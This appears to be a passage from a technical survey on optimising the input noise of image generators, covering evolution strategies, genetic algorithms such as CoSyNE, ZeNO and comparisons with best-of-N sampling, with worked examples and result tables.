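Weighted sums of noise vectors need a similar correction. If z₁, …, z_K are independent standard Gaussian vectors, w₁z₁ + … + w_Kz_K has variance Σw_k² in each coordinate. Bodin and colleagues divide the sum by √(Σw_k²), which makes it standard Gaussian. The average of two vectors x and y, for example, becomes (x + y)/√2 instead of (x + y)/2.

In *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025) tested how much this division matters to a search. They gave an image model the prompt "A vehicle" and rewarded images that matched a more specific prompt, which the model never received. An optimiser searched for the best weights for combining 3, 9 or 90 noise vectors. It clearly beat best-of-N at all three sizes with the division, but not without it.

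Rescaling a combined vector to the correct length does not always make it as good as a fresh one. Samuel and colleagues averaged between 3 and 25 noise vectors, obtained by running the sampler backwards from photographs of one kind of object. A classifier recognised that object in none of the images made from plain averages and in 28% of those made from rescaled averages. Bodin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 0.3% and 45%. They also got better results than Samuel and colleagues for other methods, so the details of the setup matter.

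### Where an evolution strategy starts

An evolution strategy draws its candidates from a search distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. After each round, it moves the distribution towards the candidates that scored well. The squared length of a typical candidate is

‖μ‖² + dσ²

The obvious starting point is μ = 0 and σ = 1, the generator's own noise distribution. The first round works exactly like best-of-N, but later updates can quickly push candidates off the shell. If the mean moves 60 units from the origin while σ stays at 1, the candidates have length 141. If σ shrinks to 0.8 while the mean is still near the origin, they have length 102. Jajal and colleagues had this problem in their early experiments, where image quality dropped significantly after a few updates.

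They solved it by setting μ to a random noise vector, which already lies on the shell, and starting with a small σ. With σ = 0.1, for example, the candidates have length 128.6. However, the search then begins in one small region, so it depends on a single random draw, much as zero-order search does. Starting with a small σ also doesn't keep the mean on the shell in later rounds, so a long run may still need rescaling.

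Willis and colleagues report a more extreme failure when they ran CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns how coordinates should vary together, directly on the noise of an image model. The search produced only black images. They attribute this to candidates that lacked the statistical properties of Gaussian noise, of which length is only one.

### Bad vectors of the right length

*Determinism of Randomness* (2025) reports that even ordinary noise vectors of similar length can produce images that differ sharply in how well they match the prompt and how many visible defects they have.

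A search can also reach vectors of the right length that random sampling would essentially never produce, such as one whose coordinates all equal 1. In 16,384 dimensions, this vector has length 128 and the same Gaussian density as any other vector of that length. Bodin and colleagues tried such constant vectors on a diffusion model and a flow model, and neither produced a realistic image. Both models also failed with the zero vector, which has the highest density of all. Neither density nor length is therefore enough to identify usable noise.

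They suggest using statistical tests of normality instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the values of all the coordinates with the bell curve, so a constant vector fails it. Some vectors obtained by running the sampler backwards from photographs reproduced their photograph well but failed the test, and mixing them often gave poor images. The mixtures also tended to fail the test, so any search that builds its first population from existing images risks the same problem.

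Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the noise is usable either, because the test ignores the order of the coordinates and therefore how the noise varies across the image. Sorting a good noise vector from smallest value to largest changes neither its length nor its test result, but turns the noise into a smooth gradient.

Rotating the noise doesn't prevent these problems, since any noise vector can be rotated into a constant vector of the same length. When Jajal and colleagues searched for noise transformations that produced small JPEG files, one evolution strategy, PGPE, reduced the average size to 18 kB, compared with 67 kB for the best of 240 random images. Its images were often nearly blank and ignored the prompt, even though every noise vector kept its original length.

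## Genetic algorithms on noise vectors

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of noise vectors instead of the single pivot used in zero-order search. The first population is drawn from a Gaussian, so with 16 candidates the first round is the same as best-of-16. Later rounds build new vectors from the ones that scored well. Starting from several vectors makes the search less dependent on luck. With 16 draws, the chance of including at least one in the top 5% is 56%, compared with 5% for a single draw.

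### One round

A typical round has five steps:

1. Generate an output from each noise vector and compute its reward.
2. Select parents by tournament. The algorithm picks a few candidates at random, and the one with the highest reward becomes a parent. Another tournament picks the second parent.
3. Cross the parents over. The child takes some coordinates from one parent and the rest from the other.
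4. Mutate the child by adding a small random number to its coordinates.
5. Form the next population from the children and the elite, which are the best few old vectors, copied unchanged.

Like best-of-N, a tournament uses only the order of the rewards. An older approach makes each candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its reward, which works badly for many image rewards. ImageReward scores are often negative, so they can't be converted directly into probabilities. HPSv2 scores are so close together that an image scoring 0.35 would be only 1.4 times as likely to become a parent as one scoring 0.25.

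With a deterministic sampler, keeping an elite ensures that the best reward never falls. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, a vector can enter the elite because of one lucky image and stay there even though its other images are mediocre.

### A small example

Suppose a noise vector has four coordinates, where the first two control the left half of an image and the last two control the right half, and the reward is z₁z₂ + z₃z₄.

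| Candidate | Noise vector | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 1.0, 0.5, −0.8) | 0.80 |
| B | (−0.3, 0.7, −1.1, −1.0) | 0.89 |
| C | (0.4, −1.5, 0.9, 0.2) | −0.42 |
| D | (−0.9, 0.6, −0.2, 1.3) | −0.80 |

In tournaments of two, A beats D and B beats C, so A and B become parents. A has a good left half and B has a good right half. A child with A's first two coordinates and B's last two is (1.2, 1.0, −1.1, −1.0), which scores 2.30. A mutation might change it to (1.3, 0.9, −1.2, −1.0), which scores 2.37. The next population could contain this child, two others, and B as the elite.

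Only four of the 16 ways to choose the coordinates give a child that beats both parents. For example, a child that takes its first and third coordinates from A and the others from B scores 0.34, because the split breaks up both good pairs. The average score over all 16 is 0.65, below the parents' average of 0.85. Crossover helps here because selection can keep the few very good children and discard the rest.

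### CoSyNE

Jajal and colleagues tested the genetic algorithm CoSyNE (cooperative synapse neuroevolution). Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen designed it to find the weights of small neural networks that balance poles on a moving cart (*Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, 2008).

We can picture CoSyNE's population as a table with one row per network and one column per weight. After scoring the networks, CoSyNE crosses and mutates the best quarter, and the children replace the worst networks. It then shuffles the values within each column, so each weight becomes part of a different network. An ordinary genetic algorithm throws away a useful weight if the rest of its network is bad. The shuffle lets CoSyNE try that weight again in another network.

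In the example above, a shuffle could produce (0.4, 1.0, −1.1, 1.3), with one number from each candidate. This vector scores −1.03 because the shuffle broke up all the good pairs.

In the hardest pole-balancing task, the network had to balance two poles without velocity information. CoSyNE solved it in 1,249 trials on average, compared with 3,521 for CMA-ES and about 415,000 for guessing weights at random. On the easiest task, random guessing needed only 199 trials, fewer than every other method except CoSyNE. The networks had a single hidden unit and therefore few weights. Gomez and colleagues warned that shuffling every weight can destroy good combinations, which could become a problem in large networks.

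Jajal and colleagues used the version of CoSyNE in EvoTorch, a Python library that Toklu, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) describe in *EvoTorch*. It scores about 1.5 times the nominal population in each round. The code of PyPop7, another optimisation library, which adapts EvoTorch's version with slight changes, shows where the extra candidates come from. With a population of 16, a round works like this:

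- The best 4 vectors produce 8 children through tournaments, crossover and mutation.
- A shuffled copy of the whole population supplies 16 more candidates.
- The algorithm scores these 24 new vectors, adds the elite, and keeps the best 16 of them all.

Fifteen rounds therefore take 360 reward evaluations, while best-of-N and zero-order search used 240 in the same study.

How useful the 16 shuffled vectors are depends on how thoroughly the algorithm shuffles. PyPop7 shuffles every column. Gomez and colleagues also proposed a gentler rule, which marks each coordinate of a candidate for shuffling with probability

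P = 1 − ((r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min))^(1/n)

Here r is the candidate's reward, r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the population, and n is the number of coordinates. A candidate halfway between the lowest and highest rewards has only about 0.7 coordinates marked on average, regardless of the vector's length. The worst candidate has all its coordinates marked, but a marked value can only swap with other marked values in its column, and there are hardly any.

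On Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16,384 coordinates, the gentler rule would therefore use two-thirds of the reward evaluations on near-copies of images the algorithm has already scored. In describing CoSyNE, Jajal and colleagues do not specify which rule their runs used.

### Does crossover make sense for noise?

Each coordinate of image noise has a position. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the noise is a 64-by-64 grid with four channels, and each grid point corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. If the noise at a point mainly affected the nearby part of the image, a child could inherit a good left half from one parent and a good right half from the other, as in the example. *Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) offers some support for this. It mentions earlier work in which editing one region of the initial noise partly changed the image, and a method called Voronoi crossover that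 recombines regions chosen by the user.

The usual forms of crossover don't divide the image into regions. Uniform crossover takes each number separately from one parent or the other, so every patch contains a mixture of both. PyPop7 uses one-point crossover, which takes everything before a random position from one parent and everything after it from the other. Programs normally store the noise one channel after another, so a cut in the middle gives the child two complete channels from each parent, each covering the whole image.

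A little algebra shows what uniform crossover does when it is equally likely to copy from either parent. Each coordinate of the child is

z = (x + y)/2 + s · (x − y)/2

where s is +1 or −1 at random. The first term is the parents' average. The second is their difference with random signs, which has no consistent pattern across the image and so acts much like fresh noise. If the parents are unrelated, both terms have variance 1/2. The child is then similar to a properly rescaled average of the parents after a very large variance-preserving mutation, with b = 0.71.

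In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the child of two unrelated parents lies about 128 units from each of them. The rescaled average of the parents would be only 98 units from each, and an additive mutation of size 0.1 moves a vector about 13 units. Crossover therefore explores widely at first. Its steps shrink as the population converges, because parents that share most of their coordinates have children close to both.

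Kumada and colleagues tested blending the parents' noise instead of swapping it. They trained one diffusion model on handwritten fives and another on pictures of sofas, using a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of its 1,000 steps. To cross two images, they gradually rotated one parent's noise towards the other's, for both the starting noise and the noise added during the first 600 steps. As the blend moved from the first parent to the second, the images generally became less like the first and more like the second, by a measure of perceptual similarity. The trend was statistically significant in every run except one with the handwritten fives.

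Kumada and colleagues expect that splicing noise by position would not work in their system, but they did not test it. An L-shaped sofa sometimes had flipped or U-shaped offspring, so positions in the noise did not seem to correspond to positions in the image. This is weak evidence about Stable Diffusion with a deterministic sampler, because they suspect that the noise added during sampling mattered more in their system than the initial noise.

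No published ablation appears to separate the effects of crossover and mutation on diffusion noise. Jajal and colleagues varied the population size and tournament size but did not report results for CoSyNE without crossover or without shuffling. CoSyNE beat zero-order search in their tests, but it also had a larger budget and kept many candidates, so the result doesn't show that crossover helped. Kumada and colleagues also did not include a mutation-only comparison. He and colleagues' EvoSearch relies on selection and mutation.

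A good test of whether crossover combines good features would be to cross each selected parent with a fresh random vector instead of another selected parent. If the children scored just as well, crossover would be acting only as a large mutation.

### Tournament size and takeover

Selection pressure is how strongly the algorithm favours the best candidates. Larger tournaments increase it, because an average candidate has a reasonable chance of winning a tournament of two but almost always faces a better candidate in a tournament of eight.

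Suppose we use selection without crossover or mutation. If copies of the best vector make up a fraction p of the population, a tournament of size k picks one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is also their expected share in the next round. The table uses this formula to estimate how quickly one vector takes over a population of 16. The last column applies to CoSyNE, assuming it holds tournaments among only the best four vectors, as in PyPop7, and can draw the same vector more than once.

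| Tournament size | Rounds until copies of the best vector fill 98% of the population | Chance that both CoSyNE parents are the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 54% |
| 8 | 2 | 82% |

When both parents are the same vector, crossover has no effect, and the child is a copy with a small mutation. At tournament size 8, CoSyNE would mostly be a local search around its best vector.

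Jajal and colleagues tested these three tournament sizes with a population of 16. As expected, the standard deviation of the rewards within the population fell faster with larger tournaments. They plotted the standard deviation and the median reward, but not the reward of the best image, so we can't tell from the ablation which size is best for a user who wants one image. The standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of variety, because quite different images can all score near the top of ImageReward's range.

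### Fast gains, then a stall

Strong selection helps at first because the initial population varies widely. Suppose the reward is a sum of separate contributions from the coordinates, which is the best case for crossover. The best 4 of 16 random vectors have an average reward about 1.2 standard deviations above the model's mean. Their children have the same average but still vary, and the best of 8 children reaches about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. This takes 24 evaluations, while best-of-N would need about 45 to reach the same reward. If children inherited nothing useful, they would be no better than random draws, and the best of all 24 vectors would average about 1.95.

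The gains slow because crossover and shuffling only rearrange numbers already in the population. With 16 candidates, each coordinate starts with 16 possible values, and selection soon removes most of them. Once the survivors are nearly identical, the only remaining source of variety is mutation, which takes small steps at size 0.1. The search then becomes local, with the same risk of getting stuck as zero-order search.

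Jajal and colleagues saw this loss of variety over 50 rounds. CoSyNE's rewards varied widely at first, but the spread soon collapsed, and the final images for a prompt looked much alike. SNES, an evolution strategy, kept a moderate spread throughout. CoSyNE still had the highest maximum and average rewards throughout the run.

Gomez and colleagues introduced shuffling partly to preserve diversity, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. This is probably because the shuffled vectors rarely survive. A thorough shuffle breaks up the combinations that selection has just found, and the resulting vectors have to compete with the elite and its children for 16 places, while a gentle one adds almost no variety.

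A larger population slows takeover. It also improved results for all three evolutionary methods that Jajal and colleagues tested, but it used more evaluations per round.

### How this differs from best-of-N

Only the first population consists of independent draws from the model. If CoSyNE then shuffles every column, each shuffled vector is still Gaussian because the shuffle does not depend on the rewards. But the shuffled vectors are not new independent draws, since they reuse numbers from the first population. After the first selection, the candidates no longer follow the model's noise distribution.

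The guarantees for best-of-N therefore don't apply to genetic algorithms. Best-of-360 makes any output at most 360 times as likely as it was under the model, but a genetic algorithm with 360 evaluations has no such limit. The formula for the chance of finding a rare output also fails, because a genetic algorithm that has settled in a poor region may have almost no chance of leaving it. Saving the best output and restarting with a fresh population can then make more sense than running more rounds.

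## Evolution strategies: SNES, PGPE and related estimators

A genetic algorithm carries its best candidates into the next round, while an evolution strategy usually keeps only its search distribution and draws new candidates from it. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. Their versions kept and mutated the best candidates, whereas modern methods such as SNES and PGPE use the rewards to estimate a gradient.

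### A gradient from reward values alone

Let R(z) be the reward of the output that the generator makes from noise z, and let π(z|θ) be the density of a search distribution with parameters θ. The average reward of its candidates is

J(θ) = ∫ R(z) π(z|θ) dz

R may have no usable gradient, but θ appears only in π, which is a formula we choose ourselves. We can therefore differentiate π and leave R alone:

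∇J = ∫ R(z) ∇π(z|θ) dz = E[R(z) · ∇log π(z|θ)]

The second step multiplies and divides by π. The term ∇log π, which statisticians call the score function, is unrelated to the reward. It gives the change in θ that makes z more likely, so the formula makes each candidate more likely in proportion to its reward.

For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, a candidate is z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The score function for μ is ε/σ, so N candidates with rewards r₁, …, r_N give the estimate

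∇J ≈ (1/(Nσ)) · Σ r_i ε_i

Averaging over candidates also smooths jumps in the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, for example, J is the probability that a candidate passes, which changes smoothly as μ moves. But the estimate is useful only if some candidates pass and others fail. If all 16 fail, every term in the sum is zero.

### One update by hand

Suppose the noise has two coordinates, μ = (0, 0), σ = 0.5, and the reward is 5 + 2z₁ + z₂. The true gradient is (2, 1). Four random perturbations might give:

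| ε | Candidate z | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2) | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| (−0.4, 1.0) | (−0.2, 0.5) | 5.1 | 0 |
| (0.6, −1.2) | (0.3, −0.6) | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.4, −0.3) | 3.9 | −1.2 |

Multiplying each perturbation by its reward and summing gives (5.52, −0.68). Dividing by Nσ = 2 gives an estimate of (2.76, −0.34), which has the wrong sign in the second coordinate. The constant 5 in the reward causes the error. It contains no information about direction, but it multiplies the sum of the four perturbations, which is not zero here, and so adds (1.5, −1.0) to the estimate.

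The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, normally the mean reward, which is 5.1 here. The estimate becomes (1.23, 0.68), about 2 degrees from the true direction. With a learning rate of 0.2, the mean of the search distribution moves to (0.25, 0.14), and the next round draws four new candidates around it.

A constant baseline doesn't bias the estimate, because the perturbations have mean zero. Using the mean reward of the same N candidates as the baseline shrinks the estimate by a factor of (N − 1)/N on average, but this changes only the step length.

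### Ranks instead of rewards

Even with a baseline, the size of the update depends on the reward's scale, and one extreme score can dominate the sum. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, replace the rewards with weights that depend only on rank. The candidate in place k gets

u_k = max(0, ln(N/2 + 1) − ln k)/S − 1/N

where S makes the first terms add up to one. With 16 candidates, the best gets a weight of 0.25, the second 0.15 and the third 0.10. Everything in the bottom half gets −0.06. The weights sum to zero, so they need no separate baseline.

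With rank weights, HPSv2 produces steps as large as ImageReward does, even though HPSv2 scores differ only by hundredths. But rank weights discard the size of the gaps between scores. In the example above, the second and third candidates have rank weights of 0.02 and −0.25, although they scored 5.1 and 5.0, and the estimated direction is about 20 degrees off. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact weighting formula was not crucial, as long as the weights depended on ranks and favoured better candidates.

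### Mirrored pairs in PGPE

PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) tests candidates in pairs on opposite sides of the mean. *Parameter-exploring Policy Gradients* (Sehnke, Osendorfer et al., 2010) developed it to train controllers for simulated robots. Earlier methods added randomness to every action, which made their gradient estimates very noisy. PGPE instead randomises the controller's parameters once at the start of each trial, and the controller then acts deterministically. Similarly, all the randomness in a deterministic image sampler is in the starting noise.

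For each perturbation δ, PGPE scores both μ + δ and μ − δ. If their rewards are r⁺ and r⁻, the updates are

μ ← μ + α · δ · (r⁺ − r⁻)/2

σ_j ← σ_j + α · ((r⁺ + r⁻)/2 − b) · (δ_j² − σ_j²)/σ_j

where α is a learning rate, j numbers the coordinates and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Any constant in the reward cancels in r⁺ − r⁻, and so does curvature that is the same on both sides of the mean.

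PGPE updates the spread using the average reward of the two candidates. The difference in their rewards can't guide this update, since both candidates are equally far from the mean. If the average is better than the baseline b, the spread grows in coordinates where the perturbation δ was unusually large and shrinks where it was small. Sehnke (2013) set out to remove this baseline in *Efficient Baseline-free Sampling in Parameter Exploring Policy Gradients*.

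In a simulated ship-steering task, Sehnke and colleagues found that PGPE learned faster with mirrored pairs of samples than with single samples scored against a baseline. Using two independent samples per update was slower than either, so the gain came from the mirroring rather than the extra sample.

Pairing also halves the number of directions tested, so 16 evaluations cover only eight. If the reward is nearly linear around the mean, 16 independent candidates with a good baseline give a better estimate. Pairs help when strong curvature or skewed rewards make the baseline misleading. Jajal and colleagues found that PGPE seemed to gain more from larger populations than CoSyNE or SNES did, possibly because it tests fewer directions with the same number of evaluations.

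### The natural gradient and SNES

The plain gradient becomes unstable when the search distribution is narrow. For a typical candidate, the updates to μ and σ are both proportional to 1/σ, so the steps are tiny when σ is large and huge when it is small. Yet σ must be small for the search to settle precisely on a peak.

The natural gradient fixes this by measuring how much an update changes the distribution, instead of how much it changes the parameters. Moving the mean by 0.1 hardly affects a Gaussian with σ = 10, but it moves a Gaussian with σ = 0.01 to an almost entirely different place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.00005 in the first case and 50 in the second. To find the direction that raises J fastest for a given small divergence, we multiply the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix

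F = E[∇log π · (∇log π)ᵀ]

For a Gaussian with independent coordinates, F is 1/σ² for the mean and 2/σ² for the standard deviation. Dividing the gradient by these values makes both updates proportional to σ, so the steps shrink as the distribution narrows.

SNES (separable natural evolution strategy) combines this with rank weights and gives each coordinate its own spread:

μ_j ← μ_j + η_μ · σ_j · Σ u_k ε_kj

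σ_j ← σ_j · exp((η_σ/2) · Σ u_k (ε_kj² − 1))

Here ε_kj is coordinate j of the perturbation for the candidate ranked k-th, and η_μ and η_σ are learning rates. σ_j grows if the best candidates lay unusually far from the mean in coordinate j and shrinks if they lay unusually close. The exponential keeps σ_j positive.

A full Gaussian would also model how coordinates vary together, but for Stable Diffusion 1.5 its covariance matrix would have about 134 million separate entries, too many to estimate from a few hundred images. SNES ignores these relationships, and on a function designed to be hard for separable methods, Wierstra and colleagues found that it needed about 10,000 times as many evaluations as the full version.

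Even the separate spreads hardly adapt in image noise. The recommended learning rate for the spread is (3 + ln d)/(5√d), which is only 0.02 for 16,384 coordinates. With 16 candidates, a typical spread changes by about 0.5% per round, mostly at random, so over 15 rounds SNES at its default settings behaves much like a method with a fixed spread. The mean doesn't move far either. With σ = 0.1, it moves about 5 units per round and 18 units in 15 rounds, compared with the 181 units between unrelated noise vectors.

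SNES needed about half as many trials as CoSyNE on a pole-balancing task with four network weights, but CoSyNE did better in the image experiments of Jajal and colleagues. Results from small problems are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on image noise.

### Refitting a Gaussian to the best candidates

The cross-entropy method updates the search distribution without an explicit gradient:

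1. Draw N candidates from a Gaussian with its own mean and spread for each coordinate.
2. Score them and keep the best few, called the elite.
3. Set the new mean and spread to those of the elite.

The refit keeps the noise at about the right length. If step 3 computes the variance by dividing by the number of elite vectors, the next candidates have the same average squared length as the elite vectors. The method can therefore start from μ = 0 and σ = 1 without quickly leaving the Gaussian shell.

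However, a small elite makes the spread collapse. With four elite vectors, the variance falls by a quarter per round on average, even if the reward is random, so about 6% of it is left after ten rounds. A larger elite or blending the new spread with the old one slows this down.

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, adapts its distribution more gradually. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes it as the state of the art for continuous optimisation. The standard version learns a full covariance matrix, so high-dimensional problems call for the diagonal version, which keeps a mean, one variance per coordinate and an overall step size. A round works like this:

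1. Draw candidates and rank them by reward.
2. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best half.
3. Blend each coordinate's variance with the squared steps of the best candidates in that coordinate. Coordinates in which the mean keeps moving the same way also gain variance.
4. Compare the mean's recent path with the path that random steps would produce. If it is longer, the steps agree with each other, so increase the overall step size. If it is shorter, they are cancelling out, so reduce it.

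Wierstra and colleagues showed that CMA-ES updates are nearly equivalent to natural-gradient updates, although its inventors derived them from separate heuristics. The main difference is that CMA-ES also keeps a memory of earlier steps, which smooths out random variation when the population is small.

### Why high dimension hurts

To see how accurate the estimated direction is, suppose the reward is linear near the mean, with gradient g. After subtracting the baseline, each candidate's reward is proportional to x_i, the component of ε_i along g. The estimate is therefore proportional to Σ x_i ε_i. Its component along g is Σ x_i², which is about N. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it is a sum of N random terms with mean zero and variance 1. Together these directions contribute a length of about √(Nd). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then

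N / √(N² + Nd) = √(N/(N + d))

With 16 candidates, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 0.23 in the 291 dimensions of EquiFM but only 0.03 in the 16,384 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the two are nearly at right angles. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take about 5,500 candidates.

This still improves on zero-order search, which uses only the direction of the best candidate. With 16 candidates, that direction has a cosine of about 0.014, so averaging over all of them makes the direction about twice as accurate for the same number of evaluations.

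A small cosine between the estimated and true gradients also does less harm than it seems to, because a step in so many dimensions can be long. If the reward were linear over the whole noise space, we could draw 240 ordinary noise vectors, average them weighted by reward, and rescale the result to the usual length. This single vector would score about 15 standard deviations above the model's mean, while the best of the 240 would score only 2.8 above it. In the experiments of Jajal and colleagues, however, SNES did about as well as best-of-240 on ImageReward. Real rewards must therefore be strongly nonlinear over such distances, so a gradient estimated at one point soon stops being useful as we move away from it.

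The estimate isn't very local either. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) notes that a perturbation is much longer than σ. With σ = 0.1 and d = 16,384 dimensions, each candidate lies about σ√d ≈ 13 units from the mean. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the estimate converges to the reward's own gradient as d grows only if σ√d shrinks to zero. Otherwise an evolution strategy follows the gradient of a smoothed reward, which may miss fine detail.

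### Convergence on a single peak

On a smooth function with one peak, adaptive search copes with high dimension far better than random search does. Suppose the reward falls with the squared distance from the peak, and the search is at distance ρ. A step of length L, at an angle with cosine c to the direction of the peak, changes the squared distance to

ρ² − 2ρLc + L²

The best step length is L = cρ, which leaves a squared distance of (1 − c²)ρ². With c² = N/(N + d), each round removes that fraction of the squared distance. Halving the distance therefore takes about 1.4d evaluations when N is much smaller than d, if every step has the best length.

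If pure random search draws points uniformly from a ball of radius ρ around the peak, only one in 2^d lands within ρ/2 of the peak. In 10 dimensions, getting that close takes about 1,000 evaluations with random search and about 14 with the evolution strategy. In 100 dimensions, it takes about 10³⁰ and 140.

For 16,384 dimensions, even the evolution strategy would need about 23,000 evaluations to halve the distance, which is far more than is practical for most image searches. Best-of-N still works well on image noise with a few hundred evaluations, because any noise vector that produces a good enough image will do. If 1% of images are good enough, 300 draws have about a 95% chance of finding one, whatever the dimension. The reward probably also has many peaks, and an evolution strategy may climb a mediocre one.

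A problem can also be easier for evolution strategies than its number of coordinates suggests. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that, in theory, the number of steps grows in proportion to the dimension, but argues that difficulty depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension. For example, giving a linear model a second copy of each input doubles its parameters without making the task harder. If most directions in noise space barely affect the reward, random movement along them does little harm as long as the noise keeps its usual length.

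### ZeNO: an evolution strategy from control theory

Kim and colleagues derived ZeNO (zeroth-order noise optimisation) from control theory. They treat the noise vector as moving in random steps, with a controller that can push it. The controller's objective is the final reward minus a penalty for pushing, proportional to λ times the squared size of the push. This penalty keeps the noise close to where the random steps alone would take it.

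Path-integral control, a branch of control theory, gives an exact solution. Apart from a scale factor, the best push is

u* = E[exp(r/λ) · ε] / E[exp(r/λ)]

Here ε is the first random step of a path, r is the reward at the path's end, and the average is over random paths with no push applied. The best push is therefore an average of random steps, weighted by the rewards they led to. Computing it requires no gradient of the reward or the generator.

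Three choices make this a practical algorithm. The first is to use the variance-preserving mutation for the random steps, with size b = √β and β = 0.01.

ZeNO uses only a one-step lookahead, which is possible because the generator turns any noise vector into a finished output that the reward can score. Looking further ahead would also make the estimate noisier, because after ten steps only about 10% of the random movement comes from the first step.

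Finally, ZeNO replaces the exponential weights with r − r̄, where r̄ is the candidates' mean reward. With few candidates, one or two can dominate an exponentially weighted average. Kim and colleagues prove that the error from this replacement is small when λ is large compared with the reward's range. In their image-generation test, the linear version scored much higher than the exponential one, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

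Each round then computes

u = (1/N) · Σ (r_i − r̄) ε_i

z ← √(1 − β) · z + √β · ε + η · u

and rescales z to length √d. The ε in the second line is fresh noise, and η sets the strength of the push.

The push is the score-function estimate with a mean-reward baseline. The candidates come from a Gaussian with mean √(1 − β) · z and standard deviation √β = 0.1, and u is 0.1 times the estimated gradient with respect to that mean. ZeNO is therefore an evolution strategy with a fixed standard deviation. Unlike SNES, it uses raw rewards, so its steps grow with the reward's scale, but all the experiments used η = 1.5.

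The fresh noise links ZeNO to Langevin dynamics, which samples from a distribution by repeatedly moving up the gradient of its log-density and adding noise. In ZeNO, the factor √(1 − β) pulls the vector towards the centre of the Gaussian, u pulls it towards higher rewards, and the noise stops it from settling on one peak. Together, these steps approximately sample from the Gaussian noise density multiplied by exp(R/α), the same reweighting that defines p*.

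The update rule implies α = √β/(2η), or about 0.033 with these settings. A noise vector whose reward is 0.1 higher is then treated as about 20 times as likely, so ZeNO is fairly close to pure maximisation for many rewards. The link to Langevin dynamics is also inexact, because Langevin dynamics doesn't include the final rescaling and estimating from 16 candidates adds extra noise. If the candidates' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.27, this extra noise is as large as the noise added deliberately.

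ZeNO was sensitive to β. On SDXL-Turbo, the aesthetic score was 6.00 with β = 0.01 but about 4.58 with β = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, probably because a larger β weakens the reward's influence if η stays the same. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 more than doubles α.

### How ZeNO compared with best-of-N

ZeNO used 16 candidates per round for 200 rounds, or 3,200 generator calls per prompt, and best-of-N used the same number. DMD2, SDXL-Turbo and LCM are diffusion-based models that make an image in one step. DFGAN is a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator that also starts from random noise. HPSv3 is a newer model of human preference.

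| Generator | Reward | No search | Best-of-N | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | GenEval counting | 0.163 | 0.838 | 0.950 |
| SDXL-Turbo | GenEval counting | 0.513 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| DMD2 | GenEval position | 0.090 | 0.840 | 0.760 |
| SDXL-Turbo | GenEval position | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.680 |
| DMD2 | PickScore | 20.49 | 22.29 | 22.68 |
| LCM | PickScore | 18.53 | 20.65 | 21.53 |
| DFGAN | PickScore | 19.48 | 21.33 | 21.34 |
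| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv3 | 9.80 | 13.69 | 14.19 |

The counting result on DMD2 is the best evidence here that an evolution strategy can find outputs that random sampling misses. GenEval has 80 counting prompts, so the scores correspond to 76 correct images for ZeNO and 67 for best-of-N. ZeNO therefore solved at least nine prompts that best-of-N failed with 3,200 draws. On SDXL-Turbo, the difference was only three prompts.

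Best-of-N did better than ZeNO on position prompts, which test spatial relations such as whether one object is to the left of another. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ZeNO's dependence on its starting noise. Each round samples close to the current vector, and small spatial differences can change the reward a lot. The lack of partial credit may also matter. If all 16 candidates score zero, ZeNO takes a small random step, whereas each new draw in best-of-N can produce an entirely different layout.

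If the scores for each prompt were normally distributed, best-of-N would need more than 20 times as many randomly drawn images to match ZeNO's average PickScore on DMD2, even though ZeNO's lead looks small. On DFGAN, ZeNO had no real advantage.

ZeNO was also competitive with two gradient-based methods, ORIGEN and Ψ-Sampler, at the same number of generator calls. On HPSv3, Ψ-Sampler scored 14.27, slightly above ZeNO, while ORIGEN scored 9.57, below the result with no search. Both methods require backpropagation through the generator and the reward.

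Kim and colleagues also compared ZeNO and best-of-N by running time, using SDXL-Turbo and PickScore on one GPU. Best-of-N led at the start, since its first batch already offered a choice of images. ZeNO had overtaken it by the 100-second mark, and after 300 seconds it reached a PickScore of 23.52, compared with 23.20 for best-of-N. With many GPUs, best-of-N could make all its images at once, while ZeNO would still have to run its 200 rounds in sequence.

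The diversity of the images for a prompt fell slightly in the early rounds and then stayed stable. This fits the Langevin interpretation, although the images could also stay varied if separate runs each climbed a nearby peak.

Kim and colleagues applied ZeNO to a one-step protein backbone generator, changing the positions and rotations of the residues in the starting noise. The share of designable backbones rose from 3% to 15% with the small generator and from 14% to 32% with the medium one. The number of distinct structural clusters per sample also rose. Other generators reached 4% and 9% with five network evaluations. The paper lists one evaluation for ZeNO, but this excludes the search, which generates and scores many backbones for each one it returns. The protein experiment has no best-of-N comparison, so it shows that search helps but not that ZeNO is better than random draws.

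## Searching fewer dimensions and adapting the step size

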